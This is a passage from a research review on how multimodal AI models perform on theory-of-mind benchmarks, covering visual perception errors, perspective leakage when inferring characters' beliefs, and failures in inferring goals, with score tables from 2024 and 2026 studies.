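The human results are stronger evidence of combining. If people had relied only on whichever input worked better for each type of question, they would have averaged about 85%, not 93.0%. The biggest gain was on questions about future actions, where people scored 68.3% with the text alone, 63.3% with the video alone and 88.9% with both. The text gives the location of a distant object, and the video shows which way the person is heading. But on the true-belief and false-belief questions, people did as well with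 the text alone as with both inputs, so those questions are of little use for testing whether people combine the two.

The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because a model might ignore the second input, fail to understand it, or use it badly. GPT-4V's overall score was about the same with and without the text, but its accuracy on some question types changed a great deal. Adding the text raised its accuracy on true beliefs from 64% to 94%, lowered it on false beliefs from 34% to 13%, and cut it from 48% to 4% on goal questions where the person has just closed a container. With both inputs, its scores on these three types were within three points of those of GPT-4, which saw only the text, so the text seems to have dominated GPT-4V's answers.

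The video should have helped with belief tracking, since only the video shows that Charles walked past the fridge. People's scores rose from 81.3% with text alone to 100% with text and video. GPT-4 scored 77% with text alone, and GPT-4V scored 59% with text and video.

GPT-4 did better when it was given written captions of the video along with the original text, scoring 56.2% with both, 48.0% with the text alone and 40.5% with the captions alone. This suggests that GPT-4V struggled partly because it had trouble extracting usable facts from the images, although 56.2% is only six points above guessing.

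Jin and colleagues' own program also scored higher with both inputs (76.7%) than with text alone (70.5%). It turns each input into a list of facts and merges the lists before reasoning about them. Where the lists conflict, it keeps the fact from the text, because visual recognition is more error-prone. The program had an advantage over the other models because the simulator gave it the true outline of every object and the true position of the person's body.

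### Missed objects and invented actions

MuMA-ToM requires more visual understanding because it provides no written inventory of the home. Shi and colleagues found that models often misread the video when an object was small or hidden by a character's body. They give two examples from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best multimodal model they tested.

In the first case, Michael asks where the carrot is and Mary sends him to the microwave, which contains no carrot. The question's premise is that Mary knows what is in the microwave, so she was most likely trying to keep him from finding the carrot. Gemini answered that she was trying to help, on the grounds that her reply was direct and relevant and that Michael's further search "is not shown".

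Shi and colleagues attribute this mistake to Gemini's failure to identify the carrot in the video, but there was no carrot in the microwave. Gemini had to detect that Michael looked inside and took nothing. Its explanation suggests that it missed the search altogether, though a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Without the outcome of the search, Gemini could use only the conversation, in which Mary sounds helpful.

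The second case involves an action that never happened. Sarah tells Michael that there is wine in the bathroom cabinet. He looks there and takes nothing. Here Gemini's job was to describe the video for LIMP, Shi and colleagues' own program for answering these questions, and it reported that Michael took the wine from the cabinet. The error then spread:

1. LIMP works out where objects were at the start from where people pick them up, so it placed the wine in the cabinet.
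2. Sarah's directions therefore appeared to be correct.
3. The question said to assume that she knew what was in the cabinet, so correct directions looked like help.
4. Asked which intention was least likely, LIMP chose hindering. The correct answer was helping.

An invented action is harder to correct from the dialogue than a missed one. If a model reports that someone "grabs some object", the conversation may reveal what the object was. But if the model falsely reports that Michael took the wine, the conversation about wine doesn't contradict it.

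Gemini's instructions may have encouraged such inventions. It was told that a moving arm "probably indicates opening a container or picking up an item", but Michael's arm would have moved when he opened the cabinet, whether or not he took anything.

Visual errors can also go unnoticed when a model makes another mistake in the same answer. Shi and colleagues use a second example to show that Gemini doesn't understand hindering. In it, Jessica sends Michael to a fridge that contains no beer. Gemini's explanation mentions the moment when he "finds it", so the model may have misjudged what happened as well as what Jessica intended. Shi and colleagues do not count how many wrong answers came from each kind of error.

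When Gemini extracted actions from the videos, they matched the true actions in meaning with 54.4% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 86.6% after GPT-4o used the text to fill in what was missing, a step in LIMP. Since this step mostly supplies the names of objects, many of the original errors were probably about what a person was holding.

### How a grasp can disappear between frames

Some models never received an image of the crucial moment. MuMA-ToM's videos average 365 frames at 10 frames per second. For models that accept only still images, such as GPT-4o in this experiment, Shi and colleagues kept one frame in every 20, so an average clip became about 18 images, two seconds apart.

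Sampling one frame every two seconds has a 50% chance of catching a one-second grasp and a 25% chance of catching a half-second grasp. InternVL 2 received eight to ten frames per clip, or roughly one every four seconds, which halves these chances.

An image of the key moment may not be enough. An image of a man with his hand in an open cabinet doesn't show whether he will take something out. The next image might show an object in his hand, if the object is large enough and his body doesn't hide it. To establish that Kevin found no magazine, a model has to compare several images and conclude that he didn't pick anything up.

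The sampling in MMToM-QA was much sparser. Video-LLaMA 2 received the most frames, 30 per clip, while GPT-4V received eight, or roughly one frame in 240. Eight images cannot show all 36 actions in the test's average video. This may be one reason GPT-4V did poorly on belief tracking, where the main evidence can be someone walking past a fridge.

But sampling doesn't explain everything. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini and VideoLlama 2 the complete videos, although such models also sample frames internally. VideoLlama 2 scored 51.1% on MuMA-ToM, almost the same as the smaller InternVL 2, which scored 50.6% with no more than ten frames. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56.4%, but the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 42.7% with the same videos. These models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sampling. Testing one model on the same clips at several frame rates would isolate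 it better.

### Is perception the whole problem?

Poor vision can explain only part of GPT-4o's errors on MuMA-ToM. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the true actions from the simulator, it scored 53.2%, compared with 50.6% when it worked from sampled frames. People score 93.5%, so the true actions closed only about 6% of the gap. With 900 questions, the 2.6-point difference could be due to chance.

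GPT-4o must therefore have had serious trouble with the reasoning that comes after perception. LIMP's result supports this conclusion, because LIMP used GPT-4o to reason about imperfect descriptions of the videos and scored 76.6%, well above GPT-4o's score on its own with perfect descriptions.

But the experiment doesn't show that perception is unimportant. A model has to see correctly and reason correctly, so better vision is of little use to a model that reasons badly. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose a model perceives a fraction *p* of the scenes correctly and reasons correctly about a fraction *r* of the scenes it has perceived. Suppose also that it guesses among the three options whenever either step fails. Then

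accuracy = *pr* + (1 − *pr*)/3

With the true actions, *p* is 1, so a score of 53.2% implies that *r* is about 0.30. The score of 50.6% from sampled frames then implies that *p* is about 0.87. A model with the same *p* that reasoned correctly 90% of the time would score about 85% from the frames and 93% from the true actions. Weak vision would therefore lower its score by about eight points, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o.

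These figures are only illustrative, because real models don't guess at random when they fail, as GPT-4V's 4% accuracy on one question type shows. Even so, visual errors lower accuracy more as reasoning improves.

Both teams also trained a model to describe household scenes better. Jin and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA 2 on 7,088 descriptions of rooms and actions. Its score with both inputs rose from 40.2% to 47.5%, which is still no better than chance. Shi and colleagues trained VideoLlama 2 to caption the actions in their training videos, and its score fell from 51.1% to 37.3%. Longer training made the results worse, and the model stopped answering with A, B or C. This kind of training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the drop is weak evidence of whether the model got better or worse at recognizing what the videos showed.

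### What the 2026 scores measure

Newer models have much higher scores than those reported in 2024. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 85.45% on MuMA-ToM and 73.84% on MMToM-QA with direct prompting, meaning without any added inference procedure. This improvement alone doesn't show that multimodal models have learned to follow the videos.

The results don't support that conclusion, because the models in Liao and colleagues' comparison worked from event traces, which are written, time-ordered lists of what people did, saw and said. Liao and colleagues built the traces from the tests' text and records of visual actions. Their prompt for closed models such as GPT-5.4 contains a story, a question, the options and an instruction to answer "using only the given story". A trace would state that Michael opened the microwave and what, if anything, he took,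 so the model would not have to find the moment, recognise the object or detect that his hands were empty.

| Test | Model | What it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM | GPT-4o | 15–30 frames and the text | 50.6% |
| MuMA-ToM | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Full video and the text | 56.4% |
| MuMA-ToM | GPT-4o | True actions in place of the video | 53.2% |
| MuMA-ToM | GPT-5.4 | Event trace | 85.45% |
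| MMToM-QA | GPT-4V | 8 frames and the text | 44.0% |
| MMToM-QA | GPT-5.4 | Event trace | 73.84% |

The fairest earlier score to compare with GPT-5.4's on MuMA-ToM is the 53.2% that GPT-4o got when given the true actions. The improvement is large and must come mainly from better reasoning or better use of the written record. Even this comparison needs caution, because Liao and colleagues list GPT-4o at 63.55% on the same test. The ten-point difference suggests that the prompt, the model version or the form of the input can affect the score more than supplying the true actions did in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

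Liao and colleagues wanted to compare ways of reasoning, so event traces were a sensible choice. When two methods receive the same trace, neither can win because it had better vision. They acknowledge that perception errors could affect the reasoning and that they have not verified how well their method copes with them. As the wine example shows, one false entry in a record can lead a program to infer the wrong intention even if every later step is sound.

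GPT-5.4's score of 85.45% on MuMA-ToM is not directly comparable with the human score of 93.5%. Human participants watched the videos and had to notice the evidence themselves, while GPT-5.4 received it in words.

On MMToM-QA, people who read only the original text, without the details of movement that the video adds, scored 82.5%. GPT-5.4 scored about nine points lower even with a trace designed to cover both the video and the text, so poor visual perception can't explain the gap. Nearly all its errors were on goal questions.

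It also can't explain the scores of two smaller open models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.33% on MuMA-ToM and InternVL3.5-8B scored 47.78%, although their prompts also described the events in words. GPT-4o scored close to this from sampled frames in 2024. "Text-only" can also be misread in results tables because its meaning varies. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, it means that the solver doesn't get information that appears only in the video. In Liao and colleagues' table, it marks methods that work from written descriptions of events, which may include what happened in the video.

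The missing comparison is a test of one current model on the raw clips and then on the event traces, with the same questions and instructions. The difference between the two scores would measure how much visual errors lower the model's score.

### Do current models still make visual errors?

Tests outside theory of mind suggest that they do, though less often than the models of 2024. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

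Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models. More reasoning time helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. This would make sense if the model has misread the scene. For example, reasoning longer about Sarah's motives will not help if the model has wrongly identified Michael as the person who took the wine.

There are three reasons not to apply the 73% to household videos. Questions with images make up 58% of the test, so visual errors would be common even if images were no harder than text. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model in an earlier group had answered incorrectly, so the test targets weaknesses and isn't a fair sample of what models see. Finally, its pictures are still, so a model doesn't have to find a brief action in a video or work out what changed between two frames.

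Consistency may be a bigger concern than average accuracy. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked the models each question several times. When a family counted as correct only if all 16 answers were right, the five best models averaged 85.8%. A home assistant that can usually tell whether someone took a bottle could still get a similar scene wrong on another day.

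Models can score higher than people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, the scores were 85.6% and 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the newest models make the carrot and wine errors of 2024.

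### Guessing from the words, or remembering the answer

A model can also score high with both inputs while barely using the video. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the best result by a general-purpose model was 66.2%, from GPT-4 given only text. Two worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 48.0%, apparently in part by revealing a pattern in the answers. GPT-4V scored 48.5% with both inputs and the same number of examples.

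Some of the conversations in MuMA-ToM also give away the answer, as in the question about Mary and the beer. Running a model with the dialogue and question but no video would show how many questions it can answer this way. A second run with the question alone would show whether the wording of the options contains clues. Shi and colleagues report neither test.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Only ToM*, argue that multimodal models rely too heavily on language priors, which are expectations that come from patterns in text rather than the scene. One example would be assuming that a person who answers a question is being helpful. To counter this, they gave models only a video and a question, and adjusted each model's internal activity while it answered.

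The first adjustment uses pairs of videos, one normal and one with small pixel changes that cause the model to make mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two, then pushed it towards the pattern for the normal video. A second adjustment pushed it towards the pattern associated with correct answers. With both adjustments, accuracy rose substantially on a test made from first-person footage of real people. This is consistent with models neglecting visual information, but we can't tell from the combined gain how much came from the first adjustment.

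A model may also answer correctly because it memorized test items during training. Shi and colleagues have put MuMA-ToM's test items on Hugging Face, as Jin and colleagues did with the text of MMToM-QA. Developers could therefore have trained newer models on these items, but public availability doesn't show that they did, or that this raised GPT-5.4's scores.

Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to reduce the risk that models have memorized the answers. Programs generate the scenes in the household tests, so researchers could produce new homes, conversations and searches from the same rules and compare a model's scores on the old and new items. A much lower score on the new items would suggest that the model had memorized some of the old answers. Repeating the comparison without the video would also show whether a high-scoring model had used the video or only the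 text.

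## Can models separate what a character believes from what is true?

In 2024, GPT-4V mostly could not separate what a character believed from what was true. In both the true-belief and false-belief questions of MMToM-QA, the correct answer is that the person thinks the object is in the container she is about to open. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4V chose this answer 94% of the time when the object was there and 13% of the time when it wasn't.

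| Solver | True belief | False belief | Belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4V | 94% | 13% | 59% |
| GPT-4, text only | 97% | 12% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5, text only | 81% | 11% | 39% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 14% | 69% |

### Why 13% is not guessing

The chance of getting 13 or fewer of 100 two-option questions right by guessing is less than one in 100 trillion, so something must have repeatedly led GPT-4V to the wrong option.

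GPT-4V probably answered from the list of what each container holds, which gives the right answer about Elizabeth's wine and the wrong one about Jennifer's cupcake. Its 94% score on true beliefs is therefore weak evidence that it understood beliefs. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that the model can work out the true state of the home from the text but confuses it with what the person believes.

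The two scores average 53.5%, which looks like guessing, but the gap between them is more informative because it measures how much the contents of the container swayed the answer. The gap was 81 points for GPT-4V and about one point, in the opposite direction, for people.

LLaVA's 14% score on false beliefs may be partly due to a preference for the negative option. It chose "she thinks there isn't one" more often than not on all three types of question.

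Tracking a person's beliefs depends on what they passed earlier, as when Charles walks past the fridge and doesn't go back to it. GPT-4V scored 59%, which is barely better than chance, since random guessing would score at least that high about 4% of the time.

Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their accuracy on false-belief questions. GPT-4V went from 13% to 16% and GPT-4 from 12% to 13%. In one question that GPT-4 got wrong, Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. GPT-4 answered that she thinks there is no water glass in the microwave, but then she would have no reason to open it.

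### What changed by 2026

The strongest models that Liao and colleagues tested no longer show this pattern, at least when they work from event traces. GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the 300 belief questions correctly, missing six. Even if all six had been about false beliefs, it would have scored 94% on that type. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94% on true beliefs, 100% on false beliefs and 94% on belief tracking.

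The written traces can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o scored only 55.67% on the belief questions in the same comparison, close to GPT-4V's earlier score from images and text. Smaller models still struggle. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 71.67%, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 42.67%, which is below chance.

However, a model could score well on these questions without keeping track of who saw what. In MMToM-QA, the solver infers a belief from an action, for example that a woman thinks the wine is in the fridge because she is opening it. No two questions have the same events and differ only in whether the person saw them, so testing whether a model tracks who saw what requires a different kind of experiment.

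### How the observer's knowledge leaks

Liao and colleagues give an example of the error such an experiment should catch. Mark searches a kitchen, checking the stove and several cabinets but not the microwave, where the salmon is. Because the full record includes the salmon's location, a solver that has read it may conclude that Mark believes the salmon is in the microwave.

This is perspective leakage. Mark has seen nothing that shows where the salmon is, and if he thought it was in the microwave, he would presumably have looked there. He knows from his search that it isn't in the places he has checked, but he has no information about the microwave. A solver has to distinguish "he doesn't know" from both "he thinks it's there" and "he thinks it isn't".

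Models can also err by basing a character's belief on events that have not happened yet. In a scene from *AffToM* (2026), a man in a balaclava is in the kitchenware aisle of a shop, and a woman later sprays him and calls him a bad person. The question is what he believes she thinks of him before she sprays him. At that point, he has no reason to think she sees him as anything but an ordinary shopper in a balaclava. Qwen3.5-27B answered that he believes she feels threatened, and cited the later spraying as evidence.

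People also sometimes confuse what a character believes with what is true. In a text-based false-belief experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. People put the chance that she would look in the blue container at between 59% and 71%, and the researchers attribute this caution to people's own knowledge of where the violin is. GPT-4o-mini made a much cruder error, predicting that she would look where the violin really was. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a human score of 83% on another set of written false-belief questions. A model that occasionally makes this kind of mistake is therefore not necessarily worse than a person.

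### Moving an object with and without a witness

Liao and colleagues tested for leakage directly by changing who saw an event and leaving the rest of the story alone. They adapted 50 scenarios from Hi-ToM, a text test about what characters believe and what they think others believe. In each scenario, a character sees an object in one place, A. Someone then moves it to B or to C, and the character either sees the move or misses it. This gives four versions of every story:

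| Version | Where the object is | Where the character thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to B, unseen | B | A |
| Moved to C, unseen | C | A |
| Moved to B, seen | B | B |
| Moved to C, seen | C | C |

Each version has two questions, one about where the object is and one about where the character thinks it is. With fifty scenarios in four versions each, there are 400 questions. Within a scenario, the background events, the wording and the order of the options stay the same, so a model that answers differently in two versions must be responding to the move or to who saw it.

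GPT-4o correctly answered every question about the object's real location and 57% of the belief questions. It answered all four belief questions correctly in only three of the 50 scenarios (6%).

The four-way score is useful because a solver can average 50%, only seven points below GPT-4o, while ignoring what the character saw. A solver that always names the object's real location is right whenever the character saw the move and wrong whenever she missed it. One that always names the original location gets the opposite results. Neither ever gets all four answers right.

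| Solver | Average on beliefs | Both unseen moves right | Both seen moves right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the real location | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always names the first location | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 32% | 42% | 6% |
| PIP-ToM without its record of who saw what | 61% | 12% | 100% | 12% |

The last row is a version of PIP-ToM, Liao and colleagues' own GPT-4o-based program, without its usual separate record of what each character has seen and heard. It got every belief question right when the character had seen the object move, but only 22% right when she hadn't. All 78 of its wrong answers about unseen moves gave the object's real location, which makes this a very clear case of leakage.

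GPT-4o's average was similar, but its errors were more varied. In 29 of the 50 scenarios, it got at least one belief wrong even though the character had watched the move. Leakage can't explain those mistakes, because the real location is the correct answer in those versions. They make up at least 29 of its 86 wrong answers about beliefs, or about a third. GPT-4o apparently had trouble both updating a belief when the character saw the move and keeping it unchanged when the character didn't.

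The experiment is well controlled but narrow. The stories were text, and all the systems used GPT-4o, which was about two years old by then. The results show how a model that has all the facts can misjudge what a character believes, but not how often current models do this or how they perform on video.

### An audit of 121 errors

Liao and colleagues also looked for leakage in the answers to existing tests. They ran PIP-ToM with and without its record on MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM, and collected the 151 questions that only the full version answered correctly. They set aside 30 social-goal questions, because an intention can't be compared with a physical fact in the same way, and reviewed the other 121 by hand.

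| Pattern in the wrong answer | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a fact the character doesn't know | 22 | 18.2% |
| Uses an event unknown to the character to explain what happened | 37 | 30.6% |
| Ties an option to the wrong object, place or action because of outside information | 17 | 14.0% |
| Fails to reason about a route or future action | 15 | 12.4% |
| Concerns a question that the true facts alone can't settle | 7 | 5.8% |
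| Reverses "most" and "least" | 6 | 5.0% |
| Names no valid option | 1 | 0.8% |
| Shows no clear pattern | 16 | 13.2% |

The first three rows cover 76 errors (62.8%) that are consistent with leakage in a broad sense. The 22 direct matches are the strongest evidence because anyone can compare the answer with the fact the character missed. Leakage is harder to establish in the other 54, where the auditors had to judge whether an unseen event had influenced the answer. In one pattern they describe, the system interprets a character's action using an outcome that the character learned about only later or not at all.

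Of the 22 direct matches, 12 were belief questions from Hi-ToM, six were belief-tracking questions from MMToM-QA, and four were MMToM-QA questions about the goal of someone who has just looked inside a container. None of the remaining 83 errors in the audit was a direct match.

These percentages come from a system with one component removed, and they cover only the errors that component would have prevented. Because the component's job is to prevent leakage, leakage probably accounts for a larger share of these errors than of an ordinary model's, so it would be wrong to conclude that it causes 62.8% of multimodal models' errors.

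### Do newer models still do it?

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models can separate a character's beliefs from the facts in a controlled text experiment. In its stories, two people move around a home, handle objects and message each other. The model reads the whole history, then reports where the objects are and where each person thinks they are. A person may have a correct belief about an object's location, an outdated one because she missed a change, or no belief at all.

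| Model | Facts about the home | Beliefs that match the facts | Out-of-date beliefs | "Doesn't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.1% | 54.3% | 8.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3% | 79.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 90.7% | 64.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 100% |

All five models did well on the facts, but their accuracy on beliefs varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 got 99% of the facts right but 71.2% of the beliefs overall. In 598 of its 821 wrong answers, the correct answer was that the person didn't know, as in Mark's case.

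When Yin, Guo and colleagues told the models which locations each person had learned about, Claude's overall score rose from 71.2% to 92.3%. Its errors had evidently come more from working out who had learned what than from drawing conclusions from that information. Qwen3.5-4B's score rose only from 49.3% to 60.2%, so it had trouble with both steps.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the Qwen models ran with extended reasoning switched off while the others used a medium setting. That difference can't explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, which both used the medium setting, though the two companies' "medium" settings may not be equivalent. Each model also answered only once.

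The same paper shows how an average can hide leakage. In a second set of stories, five people plan meetings, and some of them learn privately that a colleague's calendar has changed. Yin, Guo and colleagues scored a strategy that copies the true calendars and presents them as everyone's beliefs. It got 98.5% of the individual entries right because most entries hadn't changed, but it got none right where someone's belief was out of date, and it reproduced a person's complete view in only 20% of cases.

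### Tracking beliefs from video

Controlled tests also exist for video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used simple animations of coloured figures moving between rooms, with matched versions for true and false beliefs. *SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with scenes filmed in VirtualHome, the simulator also used in both household tests.

The model sees the scene through the eyes of one person, the observer. In the questions on belief revision, a second person first sees two similar objects, such as a bottle on each of two desks. The observer then moves one of them. The question is where the second person now thinks a particular bottle is, such as the one that started on the left-hand desk. If that is the bottle that moved, the answer depends on what the second person saw:

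- She saw someone take it and saw where it went, so she believes it is in the new place.
- She saw someone take it but not where it went, so she knows only that it has moved.
- She missed the removal but saw a bottle arrive somewhere, so she can't tell which of the two it was.
- She saw none of this, so she believes it is where it was before.

Guessing would score at least 20%, since each question had at most five options. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 42.9% of the 70 questions correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 22.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 20.0% and Qwen3.8-27B 10.0%. Keeping written notes as the video went on raised Gemini's score to 71.4% but did not improve GPT-6 Astra's.

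The models were better at inferring beliefs from video on questions in the same test that are closer to those in MMToM-QA, where the model watches someone search and has to say what she believes about the places she checked. GPT-6 Astra got 96.3% of those right and Gemini 4 Argon 87.8%. They had far more trouble when a belief depended on which parts of an event a person had seen.

On a subset of 20 belief-revision questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 25% whether it received the full set of frames or one frame every two seconds. Replacing the video with a complete written record of positions and actions raised its score to 45%, so perception accounted for some of its errors but not all.

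In many of the remaining errors, the model attributed a definite belief to someone who had no grounds for one. In 14 of the 20 questions, the second person couldn't know where the bottle was. GPT-6 Astra identified this in only five and attributed a definite belief to her in the other nine. This error is related to leakage but distinct from it, because the attributed belief need not come from the observer's own knowledge.

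Another set of questions showed leakage more clearly. The observer watches the second person look inside several cabinets, but she doesn't notice him. The model is asked which cabinets she thinks he has ruled out in their search for an object. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly listed cabinets he had seen her check, although she didn't know he had been watching. It got the same five questions wrong however many frames it received.

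The model corrected all five when given the written record, which included the position of each person's camera. It could use those positions to work out who was in whose view. In video, leakage can therefore begin as a visual error, because a model that misjudges where someone is looking will also misjudge what they know.

It is uncertain how well people would do on the belief-revision questions. Yin, Hong and colleagues report a human score of 93.6%, but it covers 70 questions, five for each of 14 types of task, and every participant was an author of the paper. On the same questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.4% and GPT-6 Astra 61.4%.

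## Why do models misjudge what a person is looking for?

On MMToM-QA, recent models are about as good as people at inferring what a person believes, but much worse at inferring what the person wants. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 answered 98.00% of belief questions correctly from event traces, but only 49.67% of goal questions. People who had the video and the text scored 97.5% on belief questions and 88.5% on goal questions.

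| Solver | What it received | Belief | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4V | Video frames and text | 55.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Event trace | 71.67% | 44.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Text, with step-by-step reasoning | 93.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Event trace | 96.00% | 57.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | Event trace | 98.00% | 49.67% |

The Claude scores come from Yi and colleagues, who used a different prompt and still found a large gap. The two teams report very different scores for GPT-4o on inferring beliefs (85.3% and 55.67%), but both report scores below 50% on goals.

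An average near 50% looks like guessing, but the scores for each type of goal question show that it often isn't.

| Solver | 2.1 Left one object, heading for another | 2.2 Stated belief | 2.3 Opened, closed, took nothing | 2.4 Future path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 90.0% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| People, text only | 85.8% | 76.7% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| People, video only | 58.5% | 60.0% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
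| GPT-4V, video and text | 56.0% | 26.7% | 4.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4V, video only | 54.7% | 26.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4, text only | 48.0% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, event trace | 66.67% | 90.67% | 2.67% | 68.00% |

### One type of question does much of the damage

In type 2.3 questions, a person opens a container, closes it and takes nothing, so the object inside is probably not what she wants. GPT-4V got three of these 75 questions right in 2024. In 2026, with direct prompting, Gemini 3.5 Flash got two right and Qwen3-VL-8B got one. Reversing all of Gemini's answers would give a score of 97.3%, so the model consistently chooses the wrong object.

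This one type pulls Gemini's average down a long way. Its accuracy on the other three types is

(66.67 + 90.67 + 68.00) / 3 ≈ 75.1%

compared with 57.00% on all four. People average 90.2% on the same three types. Leaving out type 2.3 therefore shrinks the gap between Gemini and people from about 31 points to 15.

GPT-5.4's errors must extend beyond type 2.3. It got 151 goal questions wrong, and only 75 questions are of that type. Even if it missed all 75, it also missed at least 76 of the other 225, so its accuracy on those 225 is at most 66.2%.

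### Mary and the bag of chips

The full version of Mary's question shows how much evidence a model has to ignore to get it wrong. Mary walks from the living room to the kitchen and opens six containers, closing each before she goes on to the next:

1. the second cabinet, which is empty
2. the fourth cabinet, which is empty
3. the dishwasher, which holds a water glass
4. the sixth cabinet, which is empty
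5. the seventh cabinet, which holds two plates
6. the first cabinet, which holds a bag of chips

The question is whether she has been trying to get a bag of chips or a condiment bottle. There is a condiment bottle in the microwave and another in a bedroom cabinet, and she has looked in neither place.

As Mary walks towards the first cabinet, an observer who knows it contains chips could reasonably guess that she wants them. Once she closes the door without taking them, the condiment bottle becomes the better answer. A model that doesn't account for this last action will still answer "chips", and a home assistant that made the same mistake would bring her the wrong item.

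### Does the model take the contents to be the goal?

Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V infers that the goal must be something in the container the person opens, without accounting for her changing her plan after seeing what is inside.

This would explain why GPT-4V's score fell from 48.0% to 4.0% when the text, which lists what each container holds, was added. GPT-4 with written captions of the video fell from 42.6% to 1.3% when it got the original text as well. Weaker language models avoided the error. GPT-J, which scored close to chance on most question types, got 50.7% on this one from the text. To choose the chips every time, a model has to connect the cabinet Mary opened with the list of its contents, and GPT-J probably didn't make that connection.

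Jin and colleagues got a similar result with SymbolicToM, which keeps only the sentences relevant to the question. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 25 points on types 2.1 and 2.2 but lowered it to zero on type 2.3. Removing distracting text therefore doesn't help with this error.

Prompting didn't help much either. With two worked examples, GPT-4V scored 14.7% and GPT-4, given only text, scored 0.0%. When asked to reason step by step, they scored 8.0% and 2.7%, respectively.

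These results show that the models favour the object in the opened container, but not why. The models may have failed to update their estimate of what Mary wants, as Jin and colleagues propose, or may have misinterpreted her actions.

### Does "opens it, and then closes it" hide something?

The text for Mary's question ends when she opens the first cabinet "and then closes it". It doesn't state that her hands are empty. People close a cabinet after taking something out as well as after finding nothing they want, so a reader might think she took the chips.

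The human scores give this explanation some support. People got 65.0% of these questions right from the text alone, 76.7% from the video alone and 83.3% from both. This is the only type of goal question on which they did better with the video than with the text, perhaps because the video shows whether the person took anything. With fewer than a hundred answers in each condition, the 12-point gap between text and video could be chance, but the 18-point rise from text alone to both inputs is less likely to be.

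But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. People who read the same words still chose the right answer about two times in three, while GPT-4 did so about one time in 40. The text also describes Mary opening and closing three empty cabinets in much the same words, and she can't have taken anything from those. A careful reader would conclude that these words mean only that she opened and closed a cabinet, and that picking something up would have been described separately.

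In a case from Yi and colleagues, the error is even harder to blame on the wording. Karen opens and closes a fridge, then a microwave that contains chips. The options for what she is looking for are a bag of chips and a remote control. GPT-4o had a correct record of each action and of everything Karen had seen. It wrote that she had not picked up the chips, and even that she might be looking for something else. It then chose the chips, because nothing she had done suggested that she was looking for a remote control.

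If that explanation reflects how GPT-4o reached its answer, the model identified the events correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Its reason has some basis, because few people would look for a remote control in a microwave, although the planner that controls these characters might. The evidence in Karen's question therefore conflicts, since she left the chips but was searching where people keep food. The evidence in Mary's question doesn't conflict in this way, because chips and condiments both belong in a kitchen.

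Yi and colleagues examined 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with their records, 20 from each household test. They attributed 27 of the errors to faulty reasoning from a correct record and 13 to mistakes in the record itself.

### Does the model think the search is over?

A third possibility is that the models mistake the end of the clip for the end of the search. Mary looks in one place after another, and the description stops at the cabinet with the chips. In most stories, a search that ends at an object has succeeded, but these clips can stop mid-search.

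This would explain why Gemini does so much better when the person visibly keeps going. In type 2.1, the person has also seen one of the two objects and left it, but is now walking towards another container. For example, James left two apples in the fridge and is approaching a cabinet that contains wine. According to the full text, the cabinet also contains two apples, so his destination doesn't show whether he wants apples or wine. The answer depends on the apples he left behind, just as the answer for Mary depends on the chips.

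Gemini got 66.67% of type 2.1 questions right and 2.67% of type 2.3 questions. If it always treated the contents of an opened container as the goal, it should have done badly on both. But the comparison is imperfect, because in other type 2.1 questions the container ahead may hold only the correct object. A model could then answer by naming what the person is walking towards, without considering what she left behind.

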